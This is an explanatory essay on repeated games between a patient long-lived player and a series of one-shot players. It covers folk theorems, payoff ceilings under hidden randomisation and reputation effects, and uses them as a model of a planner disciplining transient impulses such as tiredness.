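# Repeated Games Between Long-Lived and Short-Lived Players as a Model of Transient Drives

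## The two kinds of player and how they stand for a planner and an impulse

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A repeated game has many rounds, so what a player does in one round can change how others treat it in later rounds. In the best-known repeated games, the same players play every round. In another kind, one long-lived player plays every round against a series of short-lived players, who each play once and leave. A restaurant on a tourist street plays roughly this game with its diners. So does a chain store that faces a new potential competitor in each town, a case the economist Reinhard Selten analysed in 1978.

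Economists have used the same structure to describe a single person. The long-lived player represents the planner, the part of the person that makes plans. The short-lived players represent impulses, such as a craving, a flash of temper or a bout of tiredness, whose aims don't extend beyond the present episode. How well the analogy holds depends on the details of the game.

### The pieces of a repeated game

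The stage game is the single-round game that the players repeat. The running example is the product-choice game, which economists who study reputation often use. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) describes a firm that chooses between high and low effort while a customer chooses between an expensive product and a cheap one. The customer wants the expensive product only if the firm has worked hard on it, so buying it amounts to trusting the firm. In each cell below, the firm's payoff comes first and the customer's second.

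| | Customer trusts | Customer does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes high effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm makes low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that pays a player most, given what it expects the others to do. If the firm expects trust, its best response is low effort, which pays 3 where high effort pays 2. If it expects no trust, low effort is still better, paying 1 where high effort pays 0. The customer's best response depends on what she expects the firm to do. If she thinks the chance of high effort is p, trusting pays her 3p on average and not trusting pays 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, so trusting is better when p is above one half.

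A Nash equilibrium (just "equilibrium" from here on) is a combination of actions in which no player gains by changing their action alone. The only equilibrium in this game is low effort without trust, which gives each player 1. High effort with trust is not an equilibrium because the firm would switch to low effort and get 3. High effort without trust is not one because either player would gain by switching, and low effort with trust is not one because the customer would stop trusting and get 1 instead of 0. Both players would still prefer high effort with trust, which gives the firm 2 and the customer 3.

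The problem is that the customer has to choose before she can see how hard the firm has worked. If the firm could show her its effort first, it would work hard, she would trust it, and it would earn 2. This is its commitment payoff, the amount it would earn if it could publicly bind itself to its best action.

In the repeated game, the discount factor δ is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on the next round relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now, and the same payoff two rounds away is worth 8.1. A patient player has a δ close to 1, while a short-lived player behaves as if its δ were 0.

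To compare whole streams of payoffs, game theorists use the normalised payoff

(1 − δ) Σ δ^t u_t

where u_t is the payoff in round t, the count starts at t = 0, and Σ means adding up over all rounds. The factor (1 − δ) puts the total back on the scale of a single round. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 2 in every round adds up to 20, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 2 again.

Suppose customers trust the firm until it first makes low effort, and never afterwards. A firm that cheats at once gets 3 in the first round and 1 in every later one. At δ = 0.9 its normalised payoff is 0.1 × (3 + 9), or 1.2. Honest work gives 2, so the patient firm works. At δ = 0.3 cheating gives 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1, or 2.4, so the firm cheats. The two payoffs are equal at δ = 1/2. Mailath reports that when δ is at least 1/2, the firm's equilibrium payoffs without randomised strategies fill the whole interval from 1 to 2. Repetition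 makes trust possible, but there is still an equilibrium, with a payoff of 1, in which nobody ever trusts the firm.

The general result behind such calculations is the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as possible. The firm's is 1, because it can still choose between 0 and 1 when a customer refuses to trust it. Under the theorem, if all the players are long-lived and patient enough, almost any outcome that gives each of them more than its minmax payoff can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Players keep to such an outcome because a player that departs from it can expect the others to push its payoff down towards the minmax afterwards.

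The prisoners' dilemma is an example. In Mailath's version, two players who cooperate get 2 each, two who defect get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets −1. If they play once, both defect. If the game repeats without end, cooperation is an equilibrium if each player threatens to defect forever after the first betrayal. Betrayal then yields 3(1 − δ), which is no better than the 2 from cooperating once δ is at least 1/3.

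Cooperation here requires a game that is endless, or at least has no known last round. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it because they have nothing further to lose. Then nothing they do in the round before can affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The product-choice game has the same problem. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) note in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that with a fixed number of rounds and nothing hidden about the firm, the game's only equilibrium (once one rules out empty threats) is low effort and no trust in every round.

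The folk theorem also requires every player to have future payoffs to lose. Short-lived players have none, so repetition can support fewer outcomes.

### The same game as an afternoon's work

The following example retells the product-choice game as something that happens inside one person. It is an illustration that borrows the firm's and the customer's payoffs, which nobody has measured in a mind.

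Suppose someone is tired while filling in a tax return at three in the afternoon. The planner wants the return finished and promises half an hour on the sofa after one more hour of work. The tiredness is the short-lived player, and it will be gone by evening whatever happens. For the next hour it can let the work continue or resist, and resistance feels like reading the same line four times and walking to the fridge. At four o'clock the planner either keeps the promise (high effort, since resting takes up working time) or keeps working (low effort).

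If the work flows and the planner then rests, the planner gets 2, for a good hour of work less the time on the sofa, and the tiredness gets 3, for the rest. If the work flows and the planner pushes on, the return is nearly done, so the planner gets 3 and the tiredness gets 0. If the tiredness resists and the planner pushes on, the afternoon drags and each gets 1. If the tiredness resists and the planner rests, the planner loses both the hour and the half-hour and gets 0, while the tiredness gets 2.

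That last 2 is the least natural number in the story, because it makes resisting worse for the tiredness than giving way even though the rest is coming in either case. We have to assume that an hour of struggle is itself tiring, or that a half-finished form spoils the rest. Without some such assumption, the tiredness would resist whatever it expected, and no promise could help.

If we accept these payoffs, the one-round result applies here too. Once four o'clock comes, the planner always gets more by pushing on. If the tiredness eases only when a rest is likely, and a rest is unlikely, the hour goes badly and both sides get 1. But the planner is the long-lived player because it will also face later tired afternoons. The rest has to come at four o'clock, because a rest promised for the weekend would arrive after this bout of tiredness had ended.

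### Where the planner and the impulse come from

The modern version of this idea began when the economist Richard Thaler served cashews to fellow graduate students before a dinner party. In his Nobel lecture, published by Chicago Booth, he recalls that half the nuts went in a short time, so he hid the rest in the pantry, and his guests thanked him. Standard theory could not explain this, because people who don't want more nuts can leave them alone, so taking an option away should never make anyone happier.

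Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modelled the puzzle in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981) by splitting a person into a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted "doer". The doer cares only about present pleasure, while the planner wants the largest total of doer pleasures over a lifetime. They took the relation between the two from the economics of organisations, where a boss has to get workers with their own aims to do what the boss wants. The planner can restrict what the doer is able to do, as with the nuts in the pantry. It can also use willpower, which Thaler describes as something like guilt and which takes some of the pleasure out of each bite.

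An earlier model, by Robert Strotz in 1956, had already described a conflict between a person's selves, but those selves lived at different times. Today's self plans to save next year, and next year's self declines to. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Richard H. Thaler* (2017), the background paper to Thaler's Nobel prize, contrasts this with the planner and the doer, who exist at the same moment. This matters here because a long-lived player has to be present with each short-lived one. The doers are still short-lived. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, describes one planner and a set of doers, one for each date.

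The model predicts that a compulsory pension raises a person's total saving, because the scheme saves money without using up willpower and people do not cut their other saving by the same amount. The Academy cites a 2014 study by Raj Chetty and colleagues that found this. The finding is modest support for the model, because people who never look at their pension would behave the same way.

The explicit game between a long-lived and a short-lived player came later, in Fudenberg and Levine's *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (2004; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006). It treats many decisions as a game between one patient long-run self and a sequence of impulsive short-run selves, each of which plays for only one period. Fudenberg and Levine add that talk of "selves" is optional, since the model can equally be read as two subsystems producing one person's behaviour. They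 point to brain scans in which areas of the limbic system responded more strongly when a reward was available immediately. They also call the model a crude fit to the brain, since many regions seem to process information about rewards and the links between them are more complicated than top-down control.

In Fudenberg and Levine's game, the long-run self and the short-run selves have the same preferences over what happens within a period and disagree only about how much the future counts. In the tired-afternoon story, the two players disagree about the afternoon itself, since pushing on is worth 3 to one and 0 to the other. The planner has an aim that the tiredness does not share, so it has a reason to cheat the tiredness. This makes the story more like a firm with customers than like either of the published models of self-control.

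### What one has to assume

Reading the product-choice game as a mind takes four assumptions, and they are not equally safe.

The impulse must have aims, but it need not have thoughts. Tiredness or hunger has aims if some outcomes relieve it more than others, in an order steady enough to write down as payoffs. That order must also be correct, as the awkward payoff of 2 showed.

The impulse must also respond to expectations. In the game, the customer trusts when she puts the chance of high effort above one half. The matching claim is that tiredness eases when a rest is likely and builds when it is not. This does not require reasoning, since a cue that has usually come before a rest might be enough. Responding to expectations is probably the most doubtful of the four requirements, and the dual-self model does not need it. In that model, each short-run self moves after seeing what the long-run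 self has done, so it faces a simple choice that does not depend on guesses about the long-run self.

The impulse has no stake in later episodes. Fudenberg and Levine call this "a very stark assumption" in their own version, but accept it because it keeps the model simple and may be close enough in some cases. They later loosened it in *Timing and Self-Control* (2012), where they found that with a wholly short-sighted self the model's predictions depended too heavily on the exact timing of decisions, and even on adding periods in which nobody does anything. The problem went away once that self looked a little way ahead. It makes little difference, though, whether Monday's tiredness and Tuesday's are two players or one. Mailath notes that theorists routinely speak of the whole line of customers as a single player who never looks beyond the current round.

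The last assumption is about what the short-lived player, here an impulse, knows of earlier episodes, and it varies between versions of the game. In the simplest version, every customer knows everything the firm has done. In others, she has only a noisy sign of it, as when diners learn whether earlier meals were good but not how hard the kitchen worked. In the basic model that Mailath and Samuelson use, she sees such signs but not what earlier customers chose. She may learn something about the firm from her own purchase, but she then leaves, and the lesson is lost unless she passes it on. That is a reasonable simplification for customers, but a person's impulses all arise in one brain with one memory, so what the person learned on the sofa while tired on Monday could well still be there on Tuesday.

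## Why a player with one move cannot be disciplined by the future

A prisoners' dilemma shows what a long-lived player loses when its opponents play only once. In the version below, the long-lived player's payoff comes first in each cell, and every newcomer knows everything that happened in earlier rounds.

| | Short-lived player cooperates | Short-lived player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
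| Long-lived player cheats | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two move at the same time, the short-lived player cheats, because cheating gives it 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a cheater. It leaves after this round, so a threat to treat its successors badly does not deter it. The long-lived player can predict this. Cooperating would give it 0 and cheating gives it 1, and no later newcomer will reward it for having cooperated, so it cheats as well. However patient the long-lived player is, even at δ = 0.999, the only equilibrium is for both to cheat in every round.

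Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, open with this example, without the numbers, and point out that the outcome depends heavily on who moves first. Suppose the short-lived player moves first and the long-lived player sees the move before replying. The long-lived player can then cooperate with newcomers who cooperate and cheat those who cheat. If it ever cheats a cooperator, it and all later newcomers cheat from then on. A newcomer gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for cheating, because the long-lived player replies before the newcomer leaves, so the newcomer cooperates.

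Like the firm in the product-choice game, the long-lived player can then cheat and get 3 now and 1 in every later round, or stay honest and get 2 in every round. Cheating gives a discounted average payoff of 3(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 − 2δ, so honesty is at least as good when δ is at least 1/2.

So the two players cooperate for different reasons. The newcomer cooperates because the long-lived player would cheat in reply to cheating in the same round, while the long-lived player cooperates because cheating would hurt it in later rounds. In this game the long-lived player needs no patience to carry out its threat, since it gets 1 by cheating a cheat and 0 by cooperating with one. It needs patience only to keep its promise to cooperate, because by then the newcomer has already cooperated. In some other games, the threat also depends on later rounds. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) mentions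 an incumbent firm that would gain by committing itself to fight entrants but earns more in any single round by making room for one.

If the long-lived player moves first, cooperation fails again, because the newcomer sees the move and cheats regardless. Two long-lived players can cooperate in all three versions.

In the story of the tired afternoon, this means that the planner needs a move left to make before the tiredness passes. If the planner rests first and hopes for an hour of work afterwards, it has already made its move, and if the payoffs are those of a prisoners' dilemma, the tiredness gains nothing by cooperating. The rest might remove the tiredness, but then it works by changing what the person wants rather than through a bargain.

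### The best-response constraint

These results all follow from the requirement that, in equilibrium, a short-lived player's action must be a best response, in its one round, to what it expects the long-lived player to do. Repetition can change what the short-lived player expects, but it can't get that player to accept a lower payoff now for the sake of later rounds it won't play. If an action isn't a best response under any expectation, no short-lived player will take it.

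The prisoners' dilemma is an extreme case because cheating is the newcomer's best response whatever the other player does. In the product-choice game, the customer's best response depends on how much effort she expects from the firm, so repetition can sustain trust even though the two move at the same time.

Fudenberg and his co-authors proved a folk theorem for games with this restriction. Their first proposition is that, in every equilibrium and at every discount factor, the long-lived player's payoff is an average of payoffs from rounds in which the short-lived player makes a best response, and it never falls below a floor. The floor is a version of the minmax payoff. It is the lowest payoff to which short-lived players can hold the long-lived player using only actions that are best responses to something.

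In any equilibrium, each newcomer does the best it can for itself in its own round, so every round is a permitted one, and the long-lived player's payoff is a weighted average over those rounds. That payoff is also at least the floor. In equilibrium, the long-lived player correctly predicts how the next newcomer will behave, including the odds if the newcomer acts at random, so it can ignore the future and choose whatever gives it the highest payoff against that behaviour now. Since the newcomer's behaviour is a best response to some play by the long-lived player, this payoff is at least the floor. The long-lived player can do the same in every round, so it would never stick to a strategy that gave it less.

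Fudenberg and colleagues give a small game in which the restriction raises the lowest payoff to which the long-lived player can be held. The long-lived player chooses a row, U or D, and the short-lived player chooses a column.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 2 | 2, 3 | −2, −1 |
| D | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |

The column player's harshest punishment is R, which holds the row player to −2. That would be the row player's minmax payoff if both players were long-lived. But R gives the column player −1 whatever the row player does, while L always gives 2, so no short-lived player will ever choose R. Against L the row player can get 0 by playing U, and against M it can get 2, so short-lived column players cannot hold it below 0.

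A newcomer will not punish out of spite or duty to its successors. A customer who distrusts the firm buys the cheap product because that is better for her, and the firm suffers as a side effect. If the analogy with a mind holds, the same is true of impulses. Tiredness can make a planner's afternoon worse by resisting, but only when resisting is better for the tiredness.

Even the mild punishment, L, depends on the row player's own actions. If a newcomer believes the chance of D is d, L gives it 2 and M gives it 3 − 2d, so it chooses L over M only if d is at least one half. The row player therefore has to play D at least half the time during its own punishment. It then gets −1/2 or less per round, which is below its floor, so it needs some incentive to do this.

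The solution is to give the row player a chance of release from the punishment. Suppose that during the punishment the row player tosses a coin to choose between U and D, and newcomers play L. After each D, a public lottery gives the row player a small chance of moving permanently to the outcome (U, M), where its payoff is 2 a round. At δ = 0.9 the chance needed is 1 in 18. Playing D then lowers the row player's normalised payoff by 0.1 × 1 now and raises its expected later payoff by 0.9 × 1/18 × 2, which is also 0.1. The row player is therefore willing to play either action, and its normalised payoff is exactly 0.

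### A ceiling that patience does not lift

The result so far looks like the ordinary folk theorem with a higher floor and fewer feasible outcomes. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this version of the theorem holds if players can check each other's randomising after the fact, as when someone tosses a coin in public and must abide by it. Any payoff above the floor that is an average of payoffs from permitted rounds is then an equilibrium payoff for a long-lived player who is patient enough. Usually, though, players can see only each other's actions, not the probabilities with which they chose them. This hardly matters when all the players are long-lived, but when some are short-lived it can permanently lower the long-lived player's best payoff, as a second small game shows.

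| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −100 |
| D | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

Let p be the chance that the row player plays D. The newcomer's expected payoff is 2p from L, 1 from M and 103p − 100 from R, so it plays M when p is below 1/2, L when p is between 1/2 and 100/101, and R when p is higher. The row player wants the newcomer to play L. If the row player always plays U, the newcomer answers with M, and if it always plays D, the newcomer answers with R, so the row player gets 0 either way. But if it tosses a fair coin between U and D, L is a best response, and the row player's expected payoff is the average of 4 and 2, which is 3, the most it can get in any round where the newcomer plays a best response.

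If newcomers can inspect the coin, the row player can earn 3 in equilibrium. Newcomers play L as long as the row player has always followed the coin. If it ever deviates, play moves to (D, R), where it earns 0. The row player is tempted to deviate when the coin selects D, since it would earn 4 from U. At δ = 0.9, following the coin is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.9, while deviating is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4.

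Now suppose that newcomers see only U or D. Then no equilibrium gives the row player more than 2, however patient it is. To prove this in slightly simplified form, let V be the row player's highest equilibrium payoff and suppose V is more than 2.

1. After the first round, the game that remains is the same as the original one, so the remaining rounds are worth at most V. For the total to reach V, the first round must itself pay at least V on average, which is more than 2.
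2. Only the L column ever pays the row player more than 1, so the newcomer must play L with some probability. It will do so only if the row player is mixing U and D.
3. A player mixes two actions in equilibrium only if both are worth the same to it, since otherwise it would drop the worse one. So playing D must also be worth V.
4. But D pays at most 2 now, and the rest is worth at most V. So V is at most 2(1 − δ) + δV, which rearranges to V ≤ 2. This contradicts the supposition.

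Nobody can check the coin, so the row player needs a reason not to claim that it came up U every time. The only available reason is that playing U lowers its expected later payoffs. Fudenberg and colleagues construct an equilibrium that works this way and gives the row player a payoff of 2. Newcomers play L and the row player tosses its coin. After each U, a public lottery decides whether play moves to (D, R) for ever.

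At δ = 0.9, the chance that trust ends after each U must be 1 in 9. Then U is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 8/9 × 2 = 2, and D is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2. The row player earns 3 a round on average while trust lasts. But it plays U half the time, so trust has a 1 in 18 chance of collapsing each round and eventually does, even though the row player has done nothing wrong. More patience doesn't raise the payoff. At δ = 0.99, the chance of collapse after each U falls to 1 in 99, but the row player gives more weight to the distant rounds in which trust has gone. The two effects cancel exactly, so the payoff stays at 2.

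Permanent collapse is only one way to arrange this. Fudenberg and colleagues also describe target strategies, which need no public lottery. Newcomers track the row player's payoff against steady progress towards a target. When the row player gets too far ahead, both sides play the stage game's bad equilibrium until the target catches up. With a target of 2 and δ = 0.9, a single U in the opening round leads to one round of (D, R), after which trust returns. This looks more like ordinary life than a lottery that ends trust permanently, but it earns the row player no more and requires newcomers to keep careful records.

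The ceiling has a general form. For each permitted way of playing a round, look at all the actions that the long-lived player uses with some probability, and take the one that pays it least. The ceiling is the highest such worst payoff:

v* = max over permitted α of min over a in the support of α₁ of g(a, α₂)

Here α is a way of playing the round, α₁ and α₂ are the long-lived and short-lived players' parts in it, the support of α₁ is the set of actions it plays with positive probability, and g is the long-lived player's payoff. In the last game, the best permitted round mixes U and D against L, and the worse of those two actions gives a payoff of 2. Fudenberg and colleagues show that no equilibrium payoff exceeds v* at any discount factor below 1. They also show that with a single long-lived player, every payoff from the floor to v* is an equilibrium payoff if that player is patient enough.

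In the product-choice game, a customer is willing to trust when the chance of high effort is one half. A firm that chose its effort by tossing a fair coin would earn 2.5, the average of 2 and 3, if customers could inspect the coin. They can't, so the firm can earn at most 2, which agrees with the range from 1 to 2 that Mailath and Samuelson give for a patient firm. In the tired afternoon example, the planner would average 2.5 by resting at four o'clock on a random half of such days, if the tiredness still gave way every time. But the planner could always decide that today was not a day to rest. A real coin on the desk might do better than a private intention to rest about half the time, assuming that tiredness responds to odds at all.

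In *Reputation* (2016), a set of MIT lecture slides, Manea asks students to compare the floor with the commitment payoff in a Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose quantities at once and the price falls as the total rises. For example, suppose the price is 12 minus the total quantity and production costs nothing. The short-lived firm's best response to a quantity q is (12 − q)/2, so it never produces more than 6. The long-lived firm's best response to 6 is to produce 3, which gives it a floor of 9. A long-lived rival could hold it to 0 by producing 12. If the long-lived firm commits to producing 6, the short-lived firm produces 3 and the long-lived firm earns 18. Randomising would not improve on that, so here the ceiling equals the commitment payoff.

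| Game | Floor | Ceiling | Best payoff if newcomers can inspect the randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma, simultaneous moves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product choice | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Game with the costly punishment R | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Game with the coin toss | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Cournot duopoly | 9 | 18 | 18 |

Hidden randomising therefore reduces what the long-lived player can get only in games where it would gain by being unpredictable. Noisy observation can reduce it further. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information*, extended the analysis to several long-lived players and to newcomers who see only an unreliable sign of what the long-lived players did. They found that each long-lived player's best payoff is generally lower when newcomers cannot observe its actions. In games with only long-lived players, the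 same noise makes no difference in the limit of great patience, provided that the signs are informative enough to tell the players' actions apart. For the product-choice game, Mailath and Samuelson report that noisy observation lowers the upper limit on the firm's payoff to below 2, and that with some kinds of noise the only equilibrium is low effort and no trust in every round.

### Averaging without discounting

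The ceiling disappears if the long-lived player doesn't discount and cares only about its average payoff over an endless future. In the game with the coin toss, it can then earn 3 even though newcomers never see the coin. Its best payoff is 2 at both δ = 0.9 and δ = 0.999999, and jumps to 3 when discounting stops.

No finite stretch of rounds affects an average over endless rounds, so newcomers don't need to take back the gain from one lucky U at once. They can keep a running total, playing L while the row player averages 3 or less a round and R when it is ahead. By the law of large numbers, a row player with an honest coin averages 3 while newcomers play L, so the share of rounds in which it is punished shrinks towards zero, although the punishments never quite stop. A row player that always plays U gains nothing either, because newcomers switch to R whenever it gets ahead.

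This case is mainly of mathematical interest. A player who does not discount is indifferent to losing the next thousand rounds, and no firm or person is like that. For anyone who discounts even slightly, the ceiling still applies. Fudenberg and colleagues note that a player can exceed it if newcomers have some doubt about what kind of player they face, and the theory of reputation builds on that.

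### Three ways to influence a player that is about to leave

A short-lived player's choice depends on its immediate payoff from each action and on what it expects the long-lived player to do in the same round. Anyone who wants to influence that choice has to change one of these. In practice, there are three ways to do this.

One way to discipline a short-lived player is to change its immediate payoffs. In the prisoners' dilemma with simultaneous moves, cheating gains the short-lived player exactly 1 whether the long-lived player cooperates or cheats. An immediate penalty of more than 1 for cheating therefore makes cooperation its best choice, whatever it expects the long-lived player to do. Removing an action altogether has the same effect, as Thaler did with the cashews. This method works on any impulse, including one that forms no expectations, but the penalty or restriction uses up someone's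 resources. The dual-self model of self-control uses this method.

Another way to get a newcomer to cooperate is to reply while it is still there, as in the version of the prisoners' dilemma where the newcomer moves first. This also works through expectations, because the newcomer has to foresee the reply. But the reply depends on what the newcomer does, so it can make cooperation worthwhile even where cheating would be the best response to any fixed behaviour.

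The remaining way to influence a newcomer is to change what they expect the long-lived player to do in this round, regardless of how the newcomer behaves. In the product-choice game, a firm's past effort can persuade a customer to trust it, but a good record would not help in the simultaneous prisoners' dilemma, since a newcomer who expects cooperation still gains 1 by cheating. In equilibrium these expectations must be correct, so the long-lived player must have a reason to do what newcomers expect.

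A reward due tonight can motivate a player that leaves tonight, even though the promiser would save money by breaking its word, but a reward promised for next week cannot. Employment is the standard example. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) contrasted a sales contract, which settles in advance what one side will deliver, with an employment contract, which lets the employer decide later what the worker will do. He asked when people would rationally prefer employment and what limits they would put on the employer's authority. Fudenberg and colleagues cite the paper as an early use of the idea that a long-lived player treats short-lived partners well because it will have other partners in the future.

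Suppose an employer hires a different worker each day. Extra effort costs the worker 20 and is worth 50 to the employer, which promises a bonus of 30 at the end of the day. The worker has to make the effort before she knows whether the bonus will come. If she believes the promise, she expects to be 10 better off by making the effort. The employer can keep the 30, but then no later worker will believe its promise and make extra effort. The employer earns 20 a day if it keeps its promises, and 50 once if it breaks one, which is 50(1 − δ) in normalised terms, where δ is its discount factor. So it pays the bonus if δ is at least 0.6, and the worker is right to believe the promise.

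The same calculation shows how much the employer can credibly promise. A bonus of b leaves it 50 − b a day, so it will pay only if b is at most 50δ. At δ = 0.9 it can promise up to 45, so the worker should not believe a promise of 48. The worker will accept anything above 20, so if δ is below 0.4, no bonus large enough to justify the effort is credible.

The half-hour on the sofa at four o'clock is this kind of bonus. It comes before the tiredness has passed, and the planner gives up little compared with what is at stake on all the later afternoons when tiredness might give way or resist. Promising the whole evening off for the same hour would offer a bigger reward, but the planner would have more reason to break the promise once the hour was done. The arrangement also works only if the way this bout of tiredness ends affects the next one, just as the employer's works only if tomorrow's worker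 hears whether today's got her bonus.

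## How a patient player builds a reputation with short-lived opponents

So far, newcomers have known exactly what the long-lived player wants, so they could work out what it would do. Real newcomers rarely know this much. A diner can't rule out that a restaurant's owner is a proud cook who would never serve a bad meal. In 1982, game theorists found that even a slight doubt of this kind can completely change the outcome of a repeated game such as Selten's chain-store game.

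### The chain store

An incumbent firm has a shop in each of many towns. In one town after another, a competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If it does, the incumbent can fight by starting a price war or accommodate by sharing the market. Every later competitor sees what happened. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Wolitzky (2024), uses letters for two of the payoffs. This report replaces them with numbers, so the incumbent earns 2 in a town that nobody enters, and an entrant earns 1 if the incumbent accommodates it. In each pair of payoffs, the incumbent's comes first.

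| | Entrant enters | Entrant stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent fights | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| Incumbent accommodates | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose there are 1,000 towns and the incumbent adds up its profits without discounting. In the last town a price war would cost it 1 and deter nobody, so it accommodates, and the entrant foresees this and enters. As in the other games with a known last round, the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every entrant enters and the incumbent earns nothing. Economists call this the chain-store paradox because the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks absurd. Wolitzky asks what entrant 101 should do if the incumbent has fought all of the first 100, when the reasoning predicted that it would accommodate every time.

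David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proposed a solution in 1982. In their version, entrants think there is a small chance that the incumbent will fight every entrant, whatever it costs. Game theorists call a player that always plays one fixed action a commitment type. The long-lived player's reputation is the probability newcomers assign to its being such a type.

Suppose the incumbent's reputation, the probability entrants assign to it being a type that always fights, starts at 0.01. An entrant gains 1 if the incumbent accommodates and loses 1 if it fights, so it stays out when it thinks the chance of a fight is above 1/2. In the last town an ordinary incumbent accommodates, so the chance of a fight equals the reputation, and the entrant stays out only if the reputation is above 1/2.

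In the next-to-last town, an ordinary incumbent has a reason to bluff by fighting, since it loses 1 from the fight but gains 2 if the last entrant stays out. If its reputation is below 1/2, it bluffs only some of the time in equilibrium. If it always bluffed, a fight would be no evidence of toughness and the last entrant would enter anyway. If it never bluffed, a fight would prove that it was tough, so bluffing would be worthwhile. It therefore fights just often enough that a fight raises its reputation to exactly 1/2, which requires the overall chance of a fight to be twice the reputation. The next-to-last entrant stays out when that chance is above 1/2, which means a reputation above 1/4. The threshold is 1/8 one town earlier, and it keeps halving with each town before that.

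A reputation of 0.01 lies between 1/128 and 1/64, so entrants stay out until only six towns are left. With 1,000 towns, the first 994 entrants stay out, and the incumbent never has to fight them. With 10,000 towns, entry is still possible only in the last six. Even if the initial reputation is one in a million, entry starts only in the last 19 towns.

The same idea makes cooperation possible in other games with a known last round. In the prisoners' dilemma, players cooperate until the last few rounds if each player might be committed to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move.

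A weakness of this argument is that the predicted outcome depends on which commitment type the theorist adds. Adding a small chance that the incumbent always accommodates, for example, changes nothing. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986, for games between long-lived players, that a well-chosen type can support almost any outcome that every player prefers to the one-round equilibrium. When the choice of type can produce so many outcomes, no single one is very convincing.

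### The 1989 theorem

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989), Fudenberg and Levine, who later wrote the dual-self model, found a result that survives this objection. They looked for the least that the long-lived player could earn in any equilibrium, rather than trying to work out how everyone plays.

In the model, a long-lived player faces an endless series of newcomers, each of whom plays once after seeing all earlier play. The two sides move at the same time in each round. Newcomers assign some probability, however small, to the long-lived player being a commitment type, which always plays the action an ordinary long-lived player would most like to commit to. The theorem is that in every equilibrium, an ordinary long-lived player earns at least an amount that approaches its commitment payoff as its discount factor approaches 1.

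The proof is short, and the product-choice game is a good place to follow it. Suppose the firm makes high effort in every round, whatever customers do. Let μ_t be its reputation at the start of round t, and let P_t be the probability that the customer in round t puts on high effort. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Since the commitment type was certain to work hard, the rule here is simply

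μ_{t+1} = μ_t / P_t

When the customer sees high effort, the firm's reputation is divided by P_t, the probability the customer had given to high effort. If P_t was one in four, the reputation quadruples, and if the customer was certain of high effort, it doesn't change. Since P_t is never above 1, the reputation never falls while the firm keeps choosing high effort.

Now choose a number q below 1 and count the rounds in which P_t is less than q. Each one multiplies the reputation by more than 1/q, so after n of them the reputation is at least μ_0/q^n. A probability cannot exceed 1, which gives

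n ≤ ln μ_0 / ln q

where ln is the natural logarithm. This limit does not depend on how patient the firm is or on which equilibrium the players are in.

A customer trusts the firm when she puts the chance of high effort above one half, so she trusts it whenever P_t is at least 0.51. With μ_0 = 0.01 and q = 0.51, the formula gives 6.8, so customers withhold trust in at most 6 rounds. We can check this by hand, because a customer who distrusts the firm puts the chance of high effort at one half or less, and seeing high effort then at least doubles the firm's reputation. Six such rounds raise it from 0.01 to at least 0.64, and a seventh would raise it above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

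A firm that works hard gets 0 from a customer who distrusts it and 2 from one who trusts it. In the worst case, all six rounds with distrustful customers come first, and the normalised payoff is 2δ^6, which is 1.47 at δ = 0.95 and 1.88 at δ = 0.99. An ordinary firm can choose to work hard in every round, so no equilibrium can give it less than this.

For other games, Manea writes the floor as

δ^K u* + (1 − δ^K) u_min

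where K is the largest possible number of bad rounds, u* is the commitment payoff, and u_min is the least the long-lived player can get in a round while playing the committed action. The table gives this floor for the product-choice game.

| Initial reputation | Most rounds without trust | Floor at δ = 0.95 | Floor at δ = 0.99 | Floor at δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.71 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
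| 0.01 | 6 | 1.47 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1.20 | 1.81 | 1.98 |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 0.72 | 1.64 | 1.96 |

The number of bad rounds grows logarithmically as the commitment type becomes rarer, so making that type ten thousand times rarer adds only 14 rounds. The firm can get 1 by making low effort forever, so the entry of 0.72 is not a useful floor. Patience still matters, because with an initial reputation of 0.01 the floor exceeds 1 only when δ is above about 0.89.

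If newcomers have no doubt that the firm is an ordinary player, a patient firm's equilibrium payoffs in this game range from 1 to 2. If they think it might be the committed type, payoffs well below 2 are ruled out. Newcomers may also suspect the firm of being any number of other strange types, but Mailath and Samuelson stress that only the probability of the committed type matters for the lower bound on the firm's payoff. According to Wolitzky, the result holds even without a full equilibrium, as long as newcomers respond sensibly to some strategy the ordinary player might have and the ordinary player responds sensibly to them.

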